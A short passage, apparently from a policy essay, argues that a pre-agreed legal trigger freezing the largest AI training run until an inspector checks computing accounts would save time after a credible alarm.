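Late detection can still help a court compensate investors or a legislature write a better law, but the company keeps what it has learned. Deciding the response in advance would save some of the lost time. If a credible alarm legally triggered a freeze on the largest training run until an inspector had seen the computing accounts, officials would not have to spend the first two months debating what to do.
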